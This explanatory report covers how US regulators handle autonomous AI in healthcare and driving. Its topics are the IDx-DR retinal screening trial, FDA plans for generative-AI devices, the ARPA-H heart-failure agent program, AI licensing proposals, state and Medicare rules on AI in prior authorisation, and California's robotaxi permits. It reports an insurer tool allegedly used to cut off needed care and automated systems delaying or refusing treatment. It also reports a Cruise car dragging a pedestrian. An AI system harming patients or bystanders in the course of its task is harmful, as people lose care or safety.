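In April 2018 the FDA authorised an AI system to make a diagnosis by itself for the first time. The system, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a doctor reading the images. The system's authority is narrow, because the specialist still examines the patient before any treatment.

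### What the IDx-DR trial tested

The evidence came from one trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the AI's results. The trial measured how often those results matched the experts' grades on which patients had more than mild disease.

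| | Rate the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of patients with the disease whom the AI flagged) | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of patients without it whom the AI cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The company had discussed the targets with the FDA in advance, and both results exceeded them. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only required ruling out the lower rates in the first column, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below 85%.

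These results cover 819 of the 900 patients. Of the other 81, eight did not complete the procedures, 40 lacked a complete expert grading, and 33 had images that the AI rejected as too poor. If the AI had been wrong about all 40 ungraded patients, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from seeing the results until the trial ended. Doctronic's first five months of data did not have these safeguards.

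The AI missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease, or about one in eight. That is far above the failure rate required for the $50,000 refill, which was less than one in 4,000. But the AI caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, and patients with milder disease should get another chance to be diagnosed at their next annual exam. The alternative also missed many cases. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the eye exams that doctors recommend, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly caught only 33% to 73% of cases by the same grading standard.

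The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, those with an earlier diagnosis of serious retinal disease, and those who had already had retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections. The FDA's authorisation is similarly limited to patients who are at least 22, have diabetes and have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also wasn't designed to test for other eye diseases. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not flag six of them. A clinic would be wrong to take "not detected" to mean healthy eyes, and the trial could not have measured that mistake.

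### Liability and payment after authorisation

The maker accepts liability by contract for the device's errors, in place of the clinic's doctors, an arrangement that the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. The arrangement makes sense for this device because most primary care doctors can't read a retinal image well enough to catch its mistakes. A doctor who had to pay for those mistakes would have good reason to send every image to a specialist, and the device is meant to make that unnecessary. The maker's promise would not naturally cover a clinic that gets a correct result and forgets to refer the patient. If a device is likely to cause serious injury or death, the FDA can order a recall.

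The FDA authorised the system only 15 months after the trial enrolled its first patient, but payment took longer. A billing code for automated retinal exams took effect in January 2021, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, set a national price for 2022. Until then, clinics had to buy the camera and train staff with no reliable way to charge for the exam.

Payment was probably the tighter constraint in those years, but it can't have been the only one, because use stayed modest afterwards. A study of insurance claims in *NEJM AI* found clear but limited use of AI devices in routine care, according to Medical Economics' *Do no harm*. The maker of IDx-DR now reports that the system is in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. More than 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption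 of autonomous AI*, so 1,000 clinics would each have to examine more than 30,000 people to screen them all once.

Newer systems face the same obstacles. In an interview with Southwick (2026), University of Pennsylvania professor Ezekiel Emanuel expects autonomous AI to outperform clinicians at diagnosis and treatment recommendations, but sees undeveloped rules on clearance, malpractice and payment delaying its use.

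### Why an agent is harder to authorise

IDx-DR was easy to test because it takes only four photographs as input and returns one of three answers: disease detected, disease not detected, or images too poor to judge. An agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, is harder to test because it has to handle whatever a patient types. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing.

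The IDx-DR trial needed at least 149 patients with the disease and 682 without it to test one yes-or-no decision. If an agent made twenty kinds of decision and each needed a test of that size, the developer would have to enrol more than 16,000 patients, or fewer if some patients could take part in several tests.

The agent might also change before the trial ended. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the parts that can change, including the model, the prompts and the guardrails. Many developers rent their model from another company, which may update it on its own schedule. Device makers have traditionally changed their products much more slowly. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that when the maker of IDx-DR paired its software with a cheaper handheld camera,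 it ran a new study at eight clinics from March to November 2023.

The FDA's main way of handling frequent updates is the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer files the plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, it might get permission in advance to retrain a retinal scanner on new images if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 85%. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

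These plans work well for changes that a device maker can foresee and control, but less well when a supplier replaces a language model with one that behaves differently in ways the plan doesn't list. The FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. It has also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite in their own applications.

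UpDoc, a startup based at Stanford Medicine, has avoided much of this problem by not letting a language model decide doses. In June 2026 it announced FDA clearance for software that manages insulin for people with type 2 diabetes. According to Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026), a doctor writes the treatment plan and sets the limits, a language model talks to the patient, and a separate decision engine adjusts the dose within those limits. This design is close to the delegation envelope that Armesto and Kolb propose, and it means the FDA doesn't have to judge a language model's medical reasoning.

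It is less clear how the FDA classifies UpDoc's product. In September the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which includes language models. Perhaps the agency counts the product as dosing software with a conversational interface.

### Is prescribing medicine or a device?

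States license doctors and regulate the practice of medicine, while the FDA regulates the products that doctors use. The division worked while only people practised medicine. An agent that prescribes is a product that does a doctor's job, so both the states and the FDA have a claim to regulate it.

Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing belongs to the practice of medicine. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees, arguing in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that the pilot meets the definition of a device in the FDA's own guidance. A *New England Journal of Medicine* article, quoted in Steinbrook's *Outrage of the Month* (2026), reached a similar conclusion and added that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts. A second legal problem is that federal law treats a prescription drug as misbranded if a pharmacy dispenses it without a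 licensed practitioner's prescription, and it is unsettled whether software can be a "practitioner". A bill in Congress would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, but as of April it had not left committee. Bressman points out that the bill's existence suggests that current law doesn't plainly allow AI prescribing.

The FDA has not settled whether AI prescribing falls within its remit. Its August 2026 discussion paper gives prescribing a medication as an example of what a device might do, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That suggests the agency thinks it can regulate at least some AI prescribing. But on the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA disclaims any position on whether it has the legal authority for the approaches discussed. The paper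 also never specifies which software functions count as devices, according to Covington. The FDA has therefore kept its claim open without enforcing it, and Utah has gone ahead with AI prescribing.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians. KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026) explains that under the old guidance, software that gave a single recommendation was more likely to count as a device than software that gave a list, so developers padded their output with extra options. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. The guidance depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice, so it gives little basis for exempting an agent that sends the prescription itself.

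A pilot called TEMPO goes further by exempting selected digital health companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. TEMPO resembles Utah's regulatory sandbox but is run by the federal regulator.

### The August 2026 proposal

The discussion paper sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do. Crowell & Moring list four degrees of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Doctronic's first phase would count as acting under supervision, and its second as acting alone. Even with the same supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk of serious harm than starting clot-dissolving drugs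 for a stroke.

That improves on the Knight Institute's five levels, which measure only autonomy. But Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each combination would require, which is what a developer most needs to know.

The FDA's approach to testing borrows from the training of doctors. A developer would first put the finished product through benchmarks, much as a student sits exams, and then confirm the results in clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the agent makes decisions alongside a working clinic but nobody acts on them. Others include having clinicians judge real cases and, for the riskiest products, running a randomised trial. The standard might be a median clinician or the consensus of a panel, according to a second article from Digital Health Insights.

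The choice of standard could matter a great deal, because a model that matches the median doctor on average might still make mistakes that almost no doctor would, and every copy of the model would make them.

The paper also discusses whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, clinicians' review of sampled cases and checks for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that earlier FDA guidance allows this trade-off, but the agency has been reluctant to make it. The trade-off may be unavoidable for agents, because no trial of practical size can cover everything they might do. It would work only if the monitoring caught errors quickly and the FDA was willing to withdraw a product that patients had come to rely on.

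Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them. That would extend an arrangement like IDx-DR's to much broader products, for which it is harder to tell whether the model or the doctor caused an error.

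Binding rules could be years away. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance came years later.

### ADVOCATE: an agent for heart failure

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), another part of the federal government, is funding an agent that would test the FDA's process. Through a program called ADVOCATE, which opened in January 2026, ARPA-H wants to develop an agent that can read patients' records, help schedule appointments, give advice on diet and physical therapy, support diagnoses, write and change prescriptions, and recommend when a human clinician should step in. This agent would have considerably more authority than Doctronic's AI, which is not allowed to change a dose.

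ADVOCATE starts with heart failure partly for legal reasons. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, explained in BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) that a technology needs an intended use. Another reason is access to cardiologists, since nearly half of US counties have none. Patients with heart failure often wait for an appointment before a doctor raises their dose, though a cardiologist could do much of the dose adjustment over the phone.

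In September 2026 ARPA-H announced its contractors and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million program. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will each build an agent for patients. UpDoc again separates conversation from clinical authority, and each action must pass rules written by clinicians before the agent can take it. Stanford University will build a separate AI to supervise the agents after deployment. It will filter for unusual cases, check them against rules, and send the hardest to an auditing agent that explains its reasoning. This could ease the shortage of human reviewers, although a supervisor built on a model similar to the agents' might miss the same errors.

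Duke University will test the agents across five health systems and rural sites. Kaiser Permanente plans shadow deployments and randomised trials across a network of 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the agents' technical performance and clinical outcomes.

The teams building agents must apply to the FDA within 24 months of their contracts, or by about September 2028. EverGlade's *ARPA-H Launches ADVOCATE to Transform Cardiovascular Care with Agentic AI* describes a 39-month plan, with two years to build and validate prototypes followed by 15 months of large studies of outcomes, safety and cost. On that schedule, the application would be due before the large studies finish. The FDA would have to either wait for the results or authorise the agent on less evidence and rely on monitoring. The agency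 asks about this trade-off in its discussion paper.

ARPA-H estimates that success would save $28 billion a year in heart failure care alone. No agent has yet shown savings near that scale. The program also has its teams work on how insurers would reimburse the agent's care. IDx-DR's makers had to wait years after authorisation for reimbursement.

### Should an agent hold a licence?

Bressman would rather license clinical AI as a practitioner. An agent that interprets lab results, adjusts drugs and counsels patients does too many things for a system designed around pacemakers and glucose monitors. Licensing combines entry standards with continuing supervision, so it could cover a broad and changing set of skills. Bressman compares today's AI companies with the unevenly trained doctors of the nineteenth century, whom states brought under control through licensing and common educational standards.

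In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, Bressman's colleague Bergman describes how this might work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The AI would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams. It would then work under supervision, as a resident does, while clinicians reviewed a set number of its cases. It would receive a licence only after this supervised period, for defined tasks in that setting.

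Joshua Sharfstein, a former principal deputy commissioner of the FDA, opposes licensing AI agents the way clinicians are licensed. His September 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, discussed in Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), sets out six principles for overseeing them. His case against licensing is the first two principles, that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and that it can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician can. Somebody independent should therefore check the seller's claims.

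Sharfstein also wants attention to how agents are used. An agent that adjusts blood pressure drugs may be safe when a patient's own doctor recommends it, but riskier when anyone can sign up. A counselling agent may help someone who uses it in moderation and harm someone who talks to it for more than 12 hours a day. Under a principle of shared responsibility, clinicians and their professional bodies would work with developers to define which patients an agent serves, how it works with human clinicians and when patients should lose access.

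Bergman's version partly answers this objection by limiting the licence to particular tasks in a particular setting. The point about scale is harder to answer. When a state suspends a doctor, the doctor's patients have to find another one. Suspending a model that ran a thousand clinics would leave all of them without their clinician on the same day, so regulators might hesitate to do it. Unlike a doctor, who has a career to lose, an agent has nothing at stake, so any deterrent has to fall on the company.

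The exam is the weakest part of the proposal. Bressman concedes that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, since models can do well on test questions and still behave unpredictably with patients. The evidence would therefore have to come mostly from the supervised period, but a few hundred reviewed cases would show as little about rare errors as they do in Utah's pilot.

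The two sides are closer than they sound. The FDA's proposal already includes exams and supervised practice, and Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025), in *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, describe licensing as a possible complement to FDA clearance as well as an alternative. They still disagree about who should be in charge. Bressman wants national standards under a central authority, but the states may move first. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

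## Health insurance: AI may approve treatment but not refuse it

After a doctor prescribes a treatment, the patient may have to wait for an insurer to agree to pay for it. American insurers call this prior authorisation. The doctor sends the insurer a request, and someone there compares the medical records with the coverage rules and decides whether the treatment is necessary.

Insurers have two reasons to automate the review of treatment requests. Software can speed up the slow, repetitive work of checking records against rules, which also pleases doctors and patients. But each refusal also saves the insurer the price of a treatment, and refusing mainly takes a reviewer's time. If software replaces the reviewer, an insurer can refuse far more requests, and few patients will challenge it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026)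 found that insurers refused 12% to 18% of requests, depending on the market, and that the few people who appealed won 43% to 67% of the time.

### Laws that let software say yes

Several states now let software approve treatment but not refuse it. California was the first, with Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), insurers refused about a quarter of claims in the state the year before the law took effect.

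| Law | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly", but may do administrative work and detect fraud |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |

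In California, only a doctor or another licensed professional who is "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", in the California Senate's summary, may refuse to approve treatment. The AI software may not base its conclusion solely on data about groups of patients. A health plan that wilfully violates these rules commits a crime under the older act that SB 1120 amends, according to the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024).

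The Texas wording looks the strictest, since software that recommends a refusal has arguably made part of the decision, even if a doctor signs it. Arizona's law focuses on how the doctor reaches a judgement. Maryland and Nebraska have passed similar restrictions, and Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington among the states that forbid refusals by AI alone.

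Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on these laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Older federal law already generally prevents states from regulating Medicare's coverage decisions or health plans that employers fund themselves, so a Texan on Medicare depends on federal safeguards.

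### Medicare hires companies to review requests

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until this year. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs it, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Private companies use AI and clinicians to review requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers 13 kinds of non-emergency service, including spinal injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds.

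*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes one of the first patients affected, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer who drove two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February the clinic told him he now needed approval first. He went home and came back about a month later, so that one injection took ten hours of driving.

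A clinic like Curry's sends its request to the company assigned to its state. The company should typically answer within three days. An approval lasts 120 days. After a refusal, the clinic can resubmit as often as it likes and ask to speak to one of the company's clinicians. It can also treat the patient anyway, let Medicare deny the claim, and appeal. If the clinic never asks for approval, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

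The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog agency, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that a regional contractor formally pays or denies each claim but follows the company's decision. GAO concluded in May that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before the trial took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance.

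In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promises that a human clinician with relevant expertise will review every refusal, and it aims for "auto-approvals" wherever possible. CMS, like the states, therefore lets AI approve treatment but not refuse it. But companies may still dismiss a request without any medical review if, for example, it lacks a billing number or has a service code that the trial doesn't cover. In Ohio they dismissed about 22% of cases, according to Innovaccer and the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). Many of those dismissals are probably correct, but a patient whose clinic made a clerical error still has to wait.

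CMS chose companies that had automated reviews for other insurers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for records of the trial, says little is known about the AI systems. According to records EFF obtained, Innovaccer, the Ohio company, warned CMS about a month before launch that it had not fully tested its software, but CMS kept the start date.

### What a refusal earns

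The companies earn nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets the payment for a refusal at

25% × *B* × (1 − *d*) × *q*,

where *B* is what Medicare typically spends on the service in that area, *d* is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied in 2025, and *q* is a quality multiplier. A company that earns at least 85% of the available quality points has a *q* of 100%. The multiplier drops to 95% for scores from 60% to 84%, and to 90% below that. If *B* is $1,000 and *d* is 10%, each refusal pays $225 at best and $202.50 at worst.

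A company loses its payment for a refusal if the clinic successfully resubmits the request within 120 days or the claim later wins on appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can expel a company that is often wrong. These safeguards are real, but the penalty for a lower quality score is weak. Suppose a company makes 10,000 proper refusals in a quarter at $225 each, then adds 1,000 improper ones, of which clinics and patients overturn 200. The other 800 bring in $180,000. If the company's score falls one band, the penalty is about $121,500, leaving it $58,500 ahead. It loses money only if the score falls two bands. Appeals and the threat of expulsion are therefore the main deterrents.

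Normal Medicare contractors have no such incentive because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. CMS defends the new arrangement by arguing that doctors have an incentive to provide unnecessary services, since traditional Medicare pays them for each one. Some providers have billed for expensive skin substitutes or stimulators that did not help their patients.

### The first results

According to EFF, two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests between them in their first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. But Innovaccer said in August that it had logged 45,000 cases since May and was approving about 80%, apparently not counting those it dismissed.

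Delays were widespread, and one request waited 83 days. In April, Senator Cantwell's office published figures from the University of Washington's hospitals showing that answers took 15 to 20 days on average and that almost 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. Sixteen hospitals in the state reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks.

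CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies between January and March, as Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care*. CMS told Genzeon, in New Jersey, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and Genzeon took responsibility for the backlog. Zyter, in Arizona, blamed technical problems and a late start, and said that clinical review had not suffered. CMS asked Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" and later required a corrective plan from the company for missing the 72-hour deadline. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) points out that the finding about the deadline concerned Virtix's operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

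The best evidence on patients' care comes from a study in *JAMA* that compared the six states with the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that use of spinal injections fell by 15% and of other targeted services by about 20% in the first six months. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not fall significantly, so the new requirement probably caused the drop. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because clinics learned the new system. The researchers couldn't tell whether the care patients went without was necessary or wasteful, which matters most for judging the trial.

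Their study also can't distinguish patients who were refused from patients who gave up. Some may have given up, as Curry did when his clinic asked him to make a third trip to fill in a form. A rule that only clinicians may refuse doesn't help those patients, because nobody refused them.

WISeR was still running in late November. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The stopgap law that funds the government expires on 11 December. CMS may expand the trial, and a planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions.

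### When a doctor's signature is not a decision

A law can require a doctor to sign each refusal, but the doctor may barely review the claim before signing. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system matched tests with diagnoses, flagged mismatches and let doctors reject them in batches. Cigna disputed the account, saying that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that the reviews took place only after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still be billed for that treatment. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by Cigna's customers go forward, without deciding whether their allegations were true.

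No doctor can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. At that speed, one person could sign WISeR's first 20,000 refusals in under seven hours. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 3,300 hours, or six or seven clinicians working full time for the quarter. If a clinician costs $200 an hour, each review would cost about $33, well below the $225 in the earlier example. The companies could afford proper review, but the payment formula doesn't directly reward them for it.

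A second lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used these estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. They also alleged that the tool was wrong 90% of the time, on the basis that patients won about nine in ten appeals. Even if the appeals figure is right, it doesn't establish that error rate, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

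In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue because UnitedHealth's policy documents had promised that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge made no finding about how the company used nH Predict, but the ruling means that a court could have to decide what counts as a doctor making a decision.

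Besides speed, human review can be tested by how often the reviewer disagrees with the software. In Texas, WISeR's reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had looked at them, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first time. This is the strongest evidence so far that physician review can matter, and it suggests that refusals by software alone would have stopped a lot of care that qualified for coverage. If a company's doctors almost never overruled the software, either the software would be excellent or the doctors wouldn't be reading the cases, and an auditor would have to redo a sample of cases to find out which.

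EFF argues that AI recommendations influence the people who review them even when those people are free to disagree. A state could reduce this influence by requiring insurers to hide the recommendation until the doctor has reached a view. None of the three state laws in the table requires this or sets a minimum review time.

### Who pays for each kind of mistake

A wrongful refusal harms the patient, who may wait in pain, pay for the treatment or go without it. The patient knows about the refusal but often can't tell that it was wrong. The insurer could find out more easily, but would then have to pay for the treatment. A wrongful approval mostly costs the insurer or the taxpayer. The patient and doctor wanted the treatment, so they have no reason to complain, but the insurer has a strong reason to look for such errors. The best argument for letting AI approve treatment but not refuse it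 is that insurers will try to correct wrongful approvals but might prefer to overlook wrongful refusals, so a person should remain responsible for refusals.

The argument is weaker for risky procedures. CMS points out that unnecessary treatment can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so wrongly approving surgery can harm the patient as well as waste money.

The acceptable rate of improper approvals also depends on the price of the treatment. By the break-even calculation in the first section, if a review costs $30 and catches every error, software could approve $600 injections as long as fewer than 1 in 20 were improper. For a $30,000 implant, the limit would be 1 in 1,000. Insurers could reasonably let software approve the injections and keep a person checking the implants.

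Letting AI approve treatment but not refuse it probably doesn't slow useful automation much. If software alone could approve the 80% of requests that Innovaccer approves, clinicians would review only the other 20%. Medicare is also removing some reviews. Under the trial's rules, a provider that has made at least 10 requests and had 90% of them approved can skip the process for a year, and companies may set a lower threshold. Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* (2026) sets it at 80%.

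A larger weakness is that software can harm patients simply by not approving their requests. Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready, which should have protected patients at Medicare's expense. Yet in March an Ohio provider complained of waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that goes with a decision. California's ban on software that delays care addresses this problem better than a promise that clinicians will review refusals. A deadline after which requests count as approved would go further, but it would also give companies a reason to refuse requests they had no time to review.

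### Scoring a questionnaire without interpreting it

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 903, that would set a different limit for mental health. Nonalgorithmic described the bill's terms on 29 September 2026, when Governor Newsom had one day left to sign or veto it, so those terms may not have become law.

The bill would let an AI score a standard screening questionnaire and send the result to a licensed professional. The AI could not use the score to judge the patient's condition or how urgently they need care. It could talk with patients by itself only if the FDA had authorised it for that use and it complied with federal privacy law. A professional would have to review and approve diagnoses, treatment plans and other therapeutic decisions.

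It can make sense to let software report a questionnaire score but not label its severity, because scoring is mostly addition, while a label based on the total can miss a serious answer. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine questions worth up to three points each, and published cut-offs label a total of 10 to 14 as moderate. The last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. A patient could score three on that question and zero on the rest, for a total that the cut-offs label minimal.

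This explains why SB 903, unlike the insurance laws, doesn't let software give the favourable answer on its own. Wrongly approving treatment usually wastes money, but wrongly telling a suicidal patient that nothing is the matter could be fatal. The industry group TechNet objected in August, before the final amendments, that the bill would create "a clinician bottleneck" when mental health workers are already scarce. That is a real drawback, since software could flag an alarming answer within seconds, while a clinician might not see it until the next day. Letting AI move patients up the queue by itself, but never down, would avoid most of that delay and still leave a professional to decide who can safely wait.

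## Driverless cars in California: permits, suspensions and limits

A driverless car makes decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. California therefore limits in advance where, when and in what conditions a company's cars may drive themselves, and checks the results later. Remote staff can advise a stuck car, but they don't approve its ordinary driving.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's driverless cars are safe enough for public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may charge passengers for rides.

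### From a safety driver to paying passengers

A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and takes over if something goes wrong. It then needs another permit to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and a deployment permit to offer the cars to the public. The deployment permit covers only the areas, road types, speeds, hours and weather that the company lists in its application. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the current rules, requires the company to certify that it designed the car to be incapable of driving itself outside these limits.

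To sell driverless rides, a company with a deployment permit must also show the California Public Utilities Commission that it has insurance and a passenger safety plan. According to the Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the plan must explain, for example, how passengers will find the right car, how they can reach a person during the ride, and what the company will do if someone outside the car threatens them.

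In June 2026, 36 companies could test with a safety driver, but only six had ever received a permit for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone the furthest.

| Date | What Waymo could newly do | Gatekeeper |
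|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Test with a safety driver (as Google's self-driving project) | DMV |
| Autumn 2018 | Test without a driver in parts of five Silicon Valley towns | DMV |
| By December 2022 | Deploy driverless cars in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | DMV |
| August 2023 | Charge for driverless rides there | Commission |
| January and March 2024 | Add parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | DMV, then Commission |
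| March and May 2025 | Add San José and nearby areas | DMV, then Commission |
| November 2025 and August 2026 | Add more of northern and southern California, and a new vehicle | DMV, then Commission |

Progress was slowest in the almost five years between the first driverless tests, which Billington reported in *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (2018), and the first paid rides. Waymo's executives promised at the start of that period to expand the territory gradually as they gained confidence, according to Automotive Fleet. The territory has grown every year since 2023. Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) that San Diego began opening to riders in September.

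The Commission has become slower as the service has grown. It approved the 2024 expansion 50 days after the DMV did, the 2025 expansion after 63 days, and the latest one after 266 days. Waymo took almost ten weeks of that last period to apply. Commission staff then asked for more detail on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during a major disruption.

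Cities cannot veto robotaxi service. San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block its trolley tracks, and argued that local governments should have a say in whether the service comes to their communities. Commission staff replied that road safety was the DMV's responsibility and that the Commission had already rejected local control. The DMV's application requires proof that the company notified local authorities, but not their approval.

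### Cruise loses its permits

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until late 2023. In August of that year, the Commission let it run a paid service around the clock. Within days, its cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's rules at the time allowed it only to suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed excessive, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

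On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had interfered in some of them. Staff had also decided to rely on the video, so they did not mention the dragging aloud.

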